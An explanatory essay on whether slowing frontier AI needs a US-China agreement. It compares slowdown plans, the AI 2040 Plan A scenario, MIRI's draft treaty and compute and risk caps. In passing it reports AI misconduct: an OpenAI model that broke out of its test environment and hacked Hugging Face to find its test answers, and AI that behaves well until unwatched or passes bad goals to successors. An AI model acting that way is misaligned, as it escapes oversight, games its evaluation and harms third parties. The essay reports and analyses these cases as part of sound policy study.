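# Whether slowing AI worldwide requires an agreement between the United States and China

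## What a meaningful slowdown is and who would have to take part

An AI slowdown is a deliberate effort to make AI capabilities advance more slowly than they otherwise would have. Proposals for a slowdown focus on the frontier, which means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work that produces them. US companies lead that work, followed by Chinese companies. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace deliberately. Many people who want a slowdown think it has to be international, because a country that slows alone may be overtaken by the next one. Others think one country can usefully begin. The two groups disagree partly about the facts and partly about what would count as success.

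### Slowing, pausing and halting

Limits on AI development can range from a slowdown to a complete halt. The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts and policy scenarios, describes them in *How to pace the US frontier* by how companies may use their compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI). Under one option, a company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for building better models, so progress would continue slowly. If the customers' share rose to 100%, the result would be a pause, in which work on stronger AI stops for a set time or until some condition is met. A halt is a pause with no end date.

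Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, suggested a milder split in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies would put 80% of their compute into serving customers and 20% into research and training, which now get perhaps half. Kokotajlo guessed that this would slow progress by roughly a quarter to a half.

A slowdown of this kind would not take away the AI that people already use. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause uses the word loosely to mean a deal between the United States and China to slow the training of new models. The supporter explains that both countries could keep running existing ones.

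A government can slow its own companies and therefore its national frontier, but the global frontier is set by the most capable AI in any country. If the leading country stops, the global frontier stands still only until the follower catches up. If the follower then advances as fast as the leader would have, the global delay equals the length of the leader's pause or the follower's catch-up time, whichever is shorter. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. On that estimate, a six-month American pause would delay the global frontier by six months, and a five-year pause would delay it by about one year.

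### Three tests that can disagree

The most obvious measure of a slowdown is how many months it delays the global frontier of AI. A second is how much time it adds for safety work during the dangerous stage of development, when AI systems are strong enough to do great harm and people do not yet know how to keep them under control. The measure that ultimately matters is how much the slowdown reduces the chance of catastrophe.

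The three measures can give different results. For example, the leading country might pause for a year partway through the dangerous stage, which would take twelve months at full speed. If its rival reaches the same level two months into the pause and continues at the old speed, the global frontier is delayed by only two months. The leading laboratory's safety team, however, has twenty-four months for the dangerous stage instead of twelve, and can do twice the work. The effect on the chance of catastrophe depends on the rival, which is ten months ahead when the pause ends. The danger may have fallen if the rival is careful or adopts the safety team's findings, but it may have grown if the rival is reckless.

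A slowdown can also add many months at the wrong stage of AI development. The AI Futures Project found in its modelling that a fixed cap on research compute gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when haste is more dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research.

The same group calls pace an imperfect proxy for risk. In its illustrative example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover might be 75% in a full-speed race. American regulation that capped the risk each company may run, while keeping the country ahead of China, might lower that to about 40%. People still tend to measure a slowdown in months because months are easy to count, whereas the probability of catastrophe is a judgement on which experts differ widely.

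Delay can also increase the total danger. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander argues that the longer the world waits for advanced AI, the longer it stays exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats that AI might help prevent. Alexander estimates that this growing exposure will start to outweigh the shrinking risk from AI decades from now, not centuries, so the argument counts against an endless halt but hardly against a delay of a few years.

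### Why pace matters, and why the late stage is short

Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours five reasons to fear a fast arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The first is loss of control. An AI system that had the wrong goals and understood its situation might behave well until it no longer had to, in which case ordinary testing would miss the fault. Developers who did find such a fault might have to abandon a training run and start again with a different design, perhaps several times, and Kokotajlo thinks the delays would add up to far more than a few months. In a small example of AI escaping its bounds, an OpenAI model has already broken out of its test environment through unknown software flaws and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test.

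Kokotajlo worries least about misuse by criminals and terrorists, except with biological weapons, where attack may be easier than defence. The other three dangers are social and political. AI could take most jobs, leaving the people who held them without bargaining power. A few companies or officials could gain control over very large numbers of AI workers. A sudden shift in the balance of power could start a war between the United States and China. Rapid AI progress makes each of these three worse because legislatures, courts and voters still work at human speed.

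The timing is urgent because of automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train better AI systems. Human researchers currently limit how fast the frontier can move. Once AI does their work, each generation of AI can shorten the wait for the next. The AI Futures Project defines the start of this takeoff as the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. The takeoff ends when AI beats the top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. In the group's example, it lasts eighteen months at full speed.

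A one-year delay would lengthen an eighteen-month takeoff by two thirds, but would add little to several decades of ordinary progress. The group's members have median forecasts for the Automated Coder that range from 2027 to 2030. They all want strong restraint from roughly that point on, but disagree about whether it should start today. Negotiating with another country takes longer than passing a rule at home, so governments that wanted an agreement in force for the takeoff would have to start negotiating well before it.

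### From company pledges to a global treaty

The lightest form of restraint is a pledge among companies, which needs only the few firms at the frontier. It can begin without legislation, but if one firm breaks the pledge, all the others can resume racing. Domestic law removes that weakness within one country, though a US law would not bind anyone in China. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require American companies to slow down with essentially no further preparation, and could enforce the requirement through auditors with the same access as employees.

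Two governments can also match each other's restraint without signing anything. Each regulates its own companies, watches the other, and loosens its rules if the other speeds up. The AI Futures Project thinks China might match an American slowdown because it also wants AI to develop safely. This needs no negotiation, but neither side has made a promise or has a right to inspect the other.

A bilateral deal would supply a promise to slow down and, if the agreement is verified, inspections. Enforcement is harder with states than with companies. A company is unlikely to tamper with monitoring equipment in its own data centres, but a state might, so the equipment has to be harder to tamper with. A global treaty would extend the deal to other countries. PauseAI, the largest activist group in the field, wants such a treaty, with China among the signatories. In practice, only a few other countries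 may need to join, because the ones that matter most are those with major AI programmes or a part in making the chips. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres.

These forms can follow one another. David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests who is quoted in an Astral Codex Ten dialogue, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world. Under a conditional pause, nobody has to stop until the others do. The dialogue's claim that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause is true of the campaigners it quotes, but not of everyone who wants AI slowed. The AI Futures Project would prefer an international arrangement, but it supports American restraint without one, including a pause as a stopgap.

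In late 2026 the United States and China are talking about AI but have not agreed on anything that limits the pace of development. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In November the two presidents also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

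### Plans A to D

Much of the literature labels the options by letter, and the meanings of the letters have changed over time. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) orders them by how much political will they require. Plan A is strong international cooperation, with about ten years for a controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months for that work, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support.

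The AI Futures Project used a similar scheme at first. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh calls Plan B "burn the lead". Under this plan, the US government builds up a lead of at least a year and then uses it to work on safety. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which an agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, instead calls Plan C "burn the lead" and Plan B "fight China".

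The table gives the 2026 meanings. Its estimates come from a supplement to the scenario, as reported in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, estimated the takeoff lengths and the chances of avoiding takeover, but he has little confidence in the exact values. The last column shows the range of five authors' estimates. Takeoff here ends when AI becomes capable of seizing power.

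| Plan | What happens | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified international slowdown, with AI research made public | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's programme and spends the wider lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US regulates at home, without sabotage | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
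| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

A further option, Plan S, stops frontier progress altogether for at least a few years; the table has no estimates for it.

Lifland puts the chance of avoiding takeover fifteen percentage points higher under Plan C than under Plan D, although the two plans differ by only about five weeks of takeoff. Five weeks can hardly explain that gap, so much of it must come from how developers use their time. The leading company in Plan C makes a serious effort at safety, while Plan D assumes that as little as 1% of resources go to it. Plan A is the only plan in the table that adds years, but it is also the least likely to happen.

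### Necessary, sufficient, attainable

"We need an agreement with China" can mean that no meaningful slowdown is possible without one. It can also suggest that an agreement would solve the problem, or that governments could get one. These three claims are independent, but people often offer evidence for one as evidence for another. If China would never sign, for instance, an agreement is unattainable. That does not show that the United States could achieve a meaningful slowdown alone, because one may not be possible at all.

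Even the strongest advocates of an agreement do not say it would be enough. Lifland estimates a 28% chance of AI takeover under Plan A, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the chance of total catastrophe would still be roughly 15%. They are also not confident that an agreement will happen. The odds given in the interview for Plan A or something like it are 5–20%, a little above the range in the table. Combining those odds with Kokotajlo's 15% gives a chance of about 4% to 17% that such a deal happens and averts catastrophe.

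Whether an agreement is necessary depends on how much time safety requires. The AI Futures Project estimates that domestic restraint could gain at most a year or so if China does not follow, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. If one more year of careful work would be enough, American law alone might provide it. Kokotajlo expects the work to take longer, and doubts that even a decade would be enough if humans had to do all the research themselves.

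## The case that only a verified agreement will do

If making superintelligence safe takes several years longer than building it, development has to be delayed by that long. Many people who want a slowdown conclude that only a deal between the United States and China could secure the delay, and that each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. Two groups have worked out this position in detail. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Both groups start from the same argument, but they would use the extra time in very different ways.

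### The argument from being overtaken

The argument starts from the claim that superintelligence endangers everyone, whoever builds it. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI system a chosen set of goals, so Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence built soon would probably escape its makers' control, and that the damage would cross borders. In their view, governments can take precautions without being certain of this. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, such as those in the nuclear industry.

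Even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers would alarm other countries. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, that China and Russia would fear it being used to undermine their governments or assassinate their leaders.

If the danger comes from whoever develops advanced AI first, one country cannot remove it by stopping, because its rival would carry on and take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the American lead is also about six months, although the AI Futures Project has estimated that China would need about a year to catch up. The difference between six months and a year hardly matters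 to anyone who thinks the safety work needs five or ten years.

Both governments can follow this reasoning, which gives each a motive to keep going. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem. A developer might prefer that everybody stop, but one that stops alone gives up its influence and changes little. Elon Musk has indicated that his company xAI takes part in the race because superintelligence would come anyway. The fear that others will continue also limits how careful a well-meaning leader can be. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a United States determined to stay ahead can accept only regulations that delay it by a few months at most.

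Restraint therefore has to be mutual, and since neither government trusts the other, each has to be able to check that the other is complying. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the plan, describes it as fundamentally an arms control deal in which both countries take the time they need without worrying that the other is cutting corners. Inspection also lets an honest government prove its honesty. The AI Futures Project wrote short companion scenarios in which talks fail because the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance, and the two countries end up racing.

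This is a strong case that both countries have to take part in a slowdown of several years. The case that the slowdown also requires inspections is weaker, because two governments that both feared losing control of AI might hold back without a deal. Inspections matter most when one government thinks the other would gladly take that risk.

Most campaigners for a pause accept the argument. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, PauseAI wants companies to stop building the most powerful systems until people understand how to keep them safe. It also wants governments to cooperate so that no company or country goes ahead regardless, perhaps by regulating chips and banning training runs above a certain size. This fits the remark in Alexander's dialogue on pausing AI that almost nobody asks for a unilateral pause. Opponents object that China would overtake the United States, which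 is also the campaigners' reason for wanting a treaty.

### Plan A from 2027 to 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a story that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that the authors chose to have American leaders make only good decisions. China and everyone else act as the authors think they really would, and try to thwart the United States when they have a reason to. Kokotajlo calls the method "scenario scrutiny". Many ambitious plans prove unworkable once someone works out, year by year, what they would involve.

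Thomas Larsen, who led the work on the scenario, described the aim in Axios' *First look* (2026) as spreading over perhaps a decade what would otherwise happen in a single year.

In the scenario, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, but the AI race continues as before. By 2028 the AI companies have grown so large that AI dominates the presidential election, and the candidates argue over whether to race, fight China or make a deal. The scenario doesn't specify who wins.

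*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. The United States still leads in both AI and compute, but a series of alarming incidents has convinced its government that it cannot control events while the race goes on. The US president proposes joint regulation, and China accepts. Each country declares its compute, and then the whole world pauses new training runs, though existing models can keep serving customers. Over the next year or two, most major countries join the resulting Consortium, including those that make parts of the chips.

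AI development stops twice in the scenario, which is why summaries disagree about when it stops. The 2029 pause covers all new training and gives the governments time to negotiate detailed rules. Training resumes in the early 2030s, with companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek working under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate. The second pause begins in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the top human experts at almost every task. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, dates this pause to around 2035. Kokotajlo described it to 80,000 Hours as a complete stop to making AI more capable, after several years of slow progress.

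Without the deal, AI in this story would have reached the level of top experts in 2030 and superintelligence about two months later. With the deal, AI takes about five years longer to reach expert level, and then another five years, rather than two months, to reach superintelligence. About half of the ten-year delay therefore falls in a period when AI can do research as well as the best humans but is not yet superintelligent. The authors want most of the safety work to happen then.

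People living through this slowdown would still experience it as the fastest change in history, because the number of AI systems keeps growing even though their ability does not. Companies keep building data centres and robots. Kokotajlo reasons that AI able to do any human job amounts to a working population, which could double once or twice a year. In the scenario, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. Governments eventually hold growth to about one doubling a year by limiting compute and robots with tradable permits, and pay the proceeds to citizens, few of whom still have jobs. In the United States, only 8% of people are in paid work by 2036–37.

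When training resumes after the 2029 pause, it follows a rule called total research transparency. Data centres that train new models publish logs of everything they do, so anyone can see how a company designed and trained its AI and what it did to make the AI safe, while data centres that serve customers stay as private as they are now. The weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, stay secret because a hidden project could otherwise build on them and criminals could strip out the safeguards.

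The authors expect this openness to help outside scientists find faults that a company has missed or would rather not discuss. It would also show each government whether the other was following the rules. The United States would deliberately give up much of its lead by letting companies in other countries catch up, so that no single firm or state controlled all the most capable AI.

The scenario is less clear about how the two governments would settle a disagreement over what they saw. They would discuss any research that worried one of them and perhaps agree to ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is only half a deal, because it lacks a procedure for making decisions. That gap is serious because the plan requires two rivals to keep agreeing on how far to raise a ceiling.

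The story's last step comes in 2040, when researchers have become confident that AI systems share human aims and governments give those systems final control over such things as nuclear weapons. The climb to superintelligence begins soon afterwards. Alexander writes that the date is mainly there for the story, and that if the AI systems asked to wait until 2100 to be sure, people should agree. Under another provision, if the deal breaks down before the handover, both sides lose the data centres built under it, so that they would not resume the race with far more compute than before.

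### Why either government would sign

Under Plan A, the leader would have to share its advantage and the follower would have to accept foreign inspectors. Kokotajlo warns American officials about loss of control, concentration of power and war, and thinks fear of any one of these should be enough to persuade them. For example, an official who wants to beat China because it is not a democracy should also worry that whoever controlled a superintelligence might be able to end democracy in the United States.

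It is harder to see why China would agree. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that its leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously, and probably believe that time is on their side. They are unlikely to want a deal while they hold both views, so Plan A depends on at least one view changing. Incidents such as the hacking of Hugging Face might persuade China's leaders that AI is hard to control. Or they might conclude that the American advantage in compute will keep them behind during the few years that matter, in which case an enforced tie would be better for them than losing.

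The conditions for a deal are therefore narrow. A larger American lead gives China more reason to sign and the United States less. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is more likely than China to refuse, since a country that is ahead can easily persuade itself that things are going well. But if the lead disappeared, China would lose one of its main reasons to agree.

### The MIRI draft agreement

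Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, AI would stop advancing much earlier, before it could automate AI research. The draft limits training runs by FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a run uses. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs free of both. Some recent models have already exceeded the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using such models, but training another on that scale would be illegal.

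A limit on computation would not hold for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and could then fall below the monitoring threshold. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

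The draft would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to monitor, but would exempt specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to keep track of. They admit that banning research is usually a bad idea, and regret having to propose it.

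The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. Other countries matter because a halt by these two alone is estimated to last only a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join once these two have. Members would receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The treaty rests on consent between the two largest powers, but it depends on pressure, and in the end on coercion, to bind everyone else. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and on the machines that make them, and possibly sanctions. If one of them pressed on towards superintelligence, members could move to disrupting its work.

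Scher and colleagues expect the halt could last for decades. It might end when safety researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods worked. In the meantime, the United States would give up its technological lead, the world would go without many useful kinds of AI, and governments would gain surveillance powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues consider the alternative worse, because a superintelligence built on the present course might be controlled by between one and ten people.

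### Halting or going on slowly

The two plans differ mainly because their authors disagree about whether AI can help make AI safe. Scher and colleagues doubt it, because any AI strong enough to solve the problem may be too dangerous to build. They want development to stop well short of dangerous abilities, since nobody can reliably predict when those will appear. Once a system exists that can do great harm just by running, governments have to police the use of AI as well as its training.

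Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could finish the work alone in a decade, but he thinks a very large number of expert-level AI systems thinking at a hundred times human speed might need only a few years. Those systems might not be trustworthy at first. Plan A would therefore keep them in guarded data centres they could not copy themselves out of, and AI systems from other companies would monitor them and report anything suspicious to humans. Alexander concedes that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan stops at the level of top experts.

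The AI Futures Project thinks a complete halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade, so the world should use the time to make progress that would outlast it. Scher and colleagues also recognise that their agreement might fail, but they would rather prepare for a long halt and find that a shorter one was enough.

Neither group is dogmatic about this. The AI Futures Project thinks people should prefer a halt if they expect the deal to be stable and see little safety benefit in building stronger AI early on. In a discussion of the project's announcement, one of the scenario's authors called a full halt a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Another participant suggested a middle course, in which research continues but governments severely restrict the supply of compute, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years.

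The biggest practical difference between the plans is how they treat research, since Plan A would publish much of what the MIRI draft would outlaw. A critic in the same discussion feared that open publication would lead someone to an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. The critic would restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and station Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then know about such an algorithm, and each could secretly use it. Neither openness nor secrecy solves the problem once someone has found the algorithm. Both plans work only while powerful AI needs large data centres, although the MIRI draft does more to keep it that way.

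### The political will that the plans assume

One objection is that these plans assume political support, which is the hardest thing to get. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the scenario has politicians thinking like AI safety researchers by 2028. The reader wrote that most politicians regard AI and China as separate issues and would not see why regulating one requires a deal with the other. If voters turned against the AI companies, a government takeover of those companies might be the simpler and more popular response. The AI Futures Project also expected the leading companies to oppose Plan A strongly.

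Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist today, but they think it would if leaders understood the danger. They propose to start with confidence-building and transparency measures and add the more demanding ones later. Alexander gives another reason to write the plans now: in a crisis, governments tend to adopt whatever workable proposal is already available.

Kokotajlo replies that nobody claimed Plan A would happen by default, and that governments can change their minds very quickly. The Trump administration went from opposing all AI regulation to ordering a stop to the deployment of Anthropic's Claude, because it feared users could get around the safeguards. In 1941 the United States and the Soviet Union became allies almost overnight after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and their staffs planned a war together while still spying on each other. He expects cooperation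 on AI to look more like that alliance than like a treaty that both sides sign and file away.

The companies have also been less hostile than the authors expected. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter came out after the scenario, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the letter.

The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games, in which people play the governments and companies involved. In a fair number of them, though not most, the United States and China agree to unplug their data centres, but usually only after a superintelligent AI has already gone rogue, which is too late. Players risk nothing by agreeing to such a deal, so the games are weak evidence about real governments. They do suggest that governments could suddenly become willing to cooperate, but probably too late.

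A long slowdown may still require an agreement, however improbable one is, but the objection affects what to do first. A president with enough support to open American data centres to Chinese inspectors would surely have had enough to regulate American companies a year or two earlier. Kokotajlo now accepts something close to this, and regrets that nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. Under the revised order, the United States would regulate at home, see what China does, and seek the deal if China races ahead.

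### Evidence that would weaken the case

The most testable premise is that a rival overtakes any country that stops alone. It would look much weaker if the United States slowed its companies substantially and Chinese progress slowed by a similar amount. Kokotajlo thinks this could happen, because Chinese developers build largely on American work. If the gap between the best American and Chinese models stayed the same through a year of real American restraint, that would be strong evidence that a moderate slowdown does not require an agreement with China. It would be weaker evidence about a complete stop, which would give China time to close the gap even at a reduced speed.

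The case would also weaken if China limited its own frontier companies without any promise from Washington, or if researchers found a way to make advanced AI safe that took only months to carry out. The leader might then have a long enough lead to do that work without an agreement.

If a small group trained a frontier model on a few hundred ordinary chips, countries would still have as much reason to want a verified agreement, but inspectors could no longer tell whether anyone was keeping it.

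## The case that one country can slow down first

The United States can slow its AI companies without China's agreement, and China would need months to overtake it. Supporters of a national slowdown want to use those months for safety work, whether or not a treaty follows. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

Some people who think a treaty will eventually be needed also want the United States to go first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland and Amodei agree that one country can slow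 down first, but disagree about how much safety its lead can provide if no other country joins.

### Rules for compute and for research

The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *How to pace the US frontier* in under a week and calls its ideas tentative. The group would start with the easiest rule to enforce and move to better ones as the government learned how to administer them.

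The easiest slowdown to audit is a temporary pause that reserves all compute for serving customers. Because all training would be forbidden, auditors would not have to judge the purpose of any piece of research. Some progress would continue, since companies could stockpile data for later training and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

Minimum shares for customers and for safety research would be less drastic. Companies could try to get around the customers' share by having an outside firm use their models to produce training data and then buying that data. The group would therefore forbid them to buy AI-generated data or to train on what their customers do.

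The safety share is harder to police, since much research makes AI both safer and more capable, and a regulator knows less about the research than the company does. The group would therefore make companies publish the work. A company that used its safety compute to build stronger models would pay the whole cost, and its competitors would get the results too. But a company that has to publish its experiments will be reluctant to run them on its best code, so the findings may apply less well to its real systems. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the share to perhaps 25% once the arrangement worked.

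A third kind of rule restricts which AI systems can help with AI research. Companies could use a model to develop new AI only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Human researchers could work as before. The rule would have little effect if models improved slowly, but a large effect if they went from the level of a competent engineer to better than any human expert in nine months. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself therefore have little reason to oppose it. The rule would also delay the point at which a model with bad goals could sabotage research or pass those goals on to the next model. Enforcing it would be more intrusive, since auditors would have to look at what AI systems were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research.

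In November the group published a simpler plan for compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips, identify which jobs make AI more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. A cap would then limit the share of compute used to improve capabilities. In their illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%.

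Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year before the intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement that could follow automated AI research. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up an international agreement.

### Capping the risk itself

In August, the AI Futures Project favoured limiting the danger from AI directly, through a regime based on safety cases, because the pace of development is only a proxy for that danger. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

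The government would appoint several outside organisations as risk assessors and give them the same access to each frontier company that its employees have. Each assessor would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average these estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company, and forbid any company from exceeding a set limit on the average.

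A company above the limit could slow down, switch to a safer design, or monitor its AI systems more closely. Unlike a rule about compute, the limit would give a company a strong reason to withdraw a model it caught trying to give its successor the wrong goals. A company with a convincing safety case could move faster. The assessors would have to anticipate risks, because nobody could correct the regime after a takeover.

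The group would limit risk to the level that the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China, and would adjust the limit in response to China's actions. In the group's example of an eighteen-month takeoff, the regime lowers the chance of takeover from 75% to about 40%, equivalent to an average risk of roughly 1% per month for each of three frontier companies.

Three companies over eighteen months make 54 company-months, and a 1% risk in each gives a total risk of about 42%. If the regime stretched the takeoff to thirty months and kept the same monthly limit, the total would be about 60%. A slower takeoff is safer only if the monthly risk falls enough to more than offset the extra months.

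The figures of 75% and 40% are judgements, and the group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Even 40% is very high. US aviation rules allow an aircraft a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If the example is roughly right, American regulation would remove almost half the danger but still leave a risk far above what other industries accept.

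By the end of November the group had turned against using safety cases to set the pace for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous work might continue with official approval. Westover also objects that blocking only unsafe deployments does not address the risk of someone stealing a company's methods. This objection applies more to the version popular in the AI industry than to the August proposal, which would assess everything a company does.

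Westover prefers cruder rules as a stopgap. For example, the government could ban the use of models less than six months old in AI research, or limit companies' research compute to 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Such rules would sometimes hold back harmless work, but the government could enforce them without assessors first agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

### Amodei's limit on the slowdown

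Amodei used to see little point in slowing down because he thought the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Two developments changed his mind. AI began to advance much faster from about the summer of 2026 because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation, and then the Hugging Face attack happened. He fears that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents as misaligned as the one behind the attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

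He also thinks extra time has become more useful because researchers can now study real examples of deception and cheating. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order, and the first two don't require China's cooperation. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like that of employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such cooperation difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

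China still limits how far the second step can go. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei argues democracies can slow down only by the amount of their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, he expects those projects to pull ahead and run the same risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if the Chinese projects avoided a disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

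This limit makes it hard for Amodei to get the year or two he wants. The AI Futures Project thinks China could catch up in that time or less, so the American lead would probably have to grow. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wants a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes his prediction that such measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

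The plan can therefore begin without China's consent, but carrying it out would probably antagonise China. Stan reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by acknowledging that Chinese cooperation is needed while trying to hold China back. The two aims are compatible if a longer lead persuades China to negotiate, but the first official response was hostile.

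Critics in the United States question whether being overtaken by China would be as bad as Amodei thinks. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, criticizes Amodei for implying without evidence that people in China do not care about losing control of AI. If Chinese developers are careful, the United States has less to fear from letting them catch up.

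Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it has to lead in. A country with the best model might still have fewer factories or worse drones, and a lead on a benchmark may disappear with the next release. If military strength depends on much more than the best model, a short Chinese lead in models would be less dangerous, and the United States could slow down for longer than Amodei's limit allows.

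Amodei went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he proposes a law with a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This is a shorter version of the nine-month rule.

Lifland estimates that applying such a wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty.

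Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Lifland reads Amodei's essay as implying that domestic measures could be enough to do this. He disagrees because he thinks it would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei gives people who worry about China a more modest answer, that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, which Lifland could accept and still want a treaty.

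### Cheap rules and preparations

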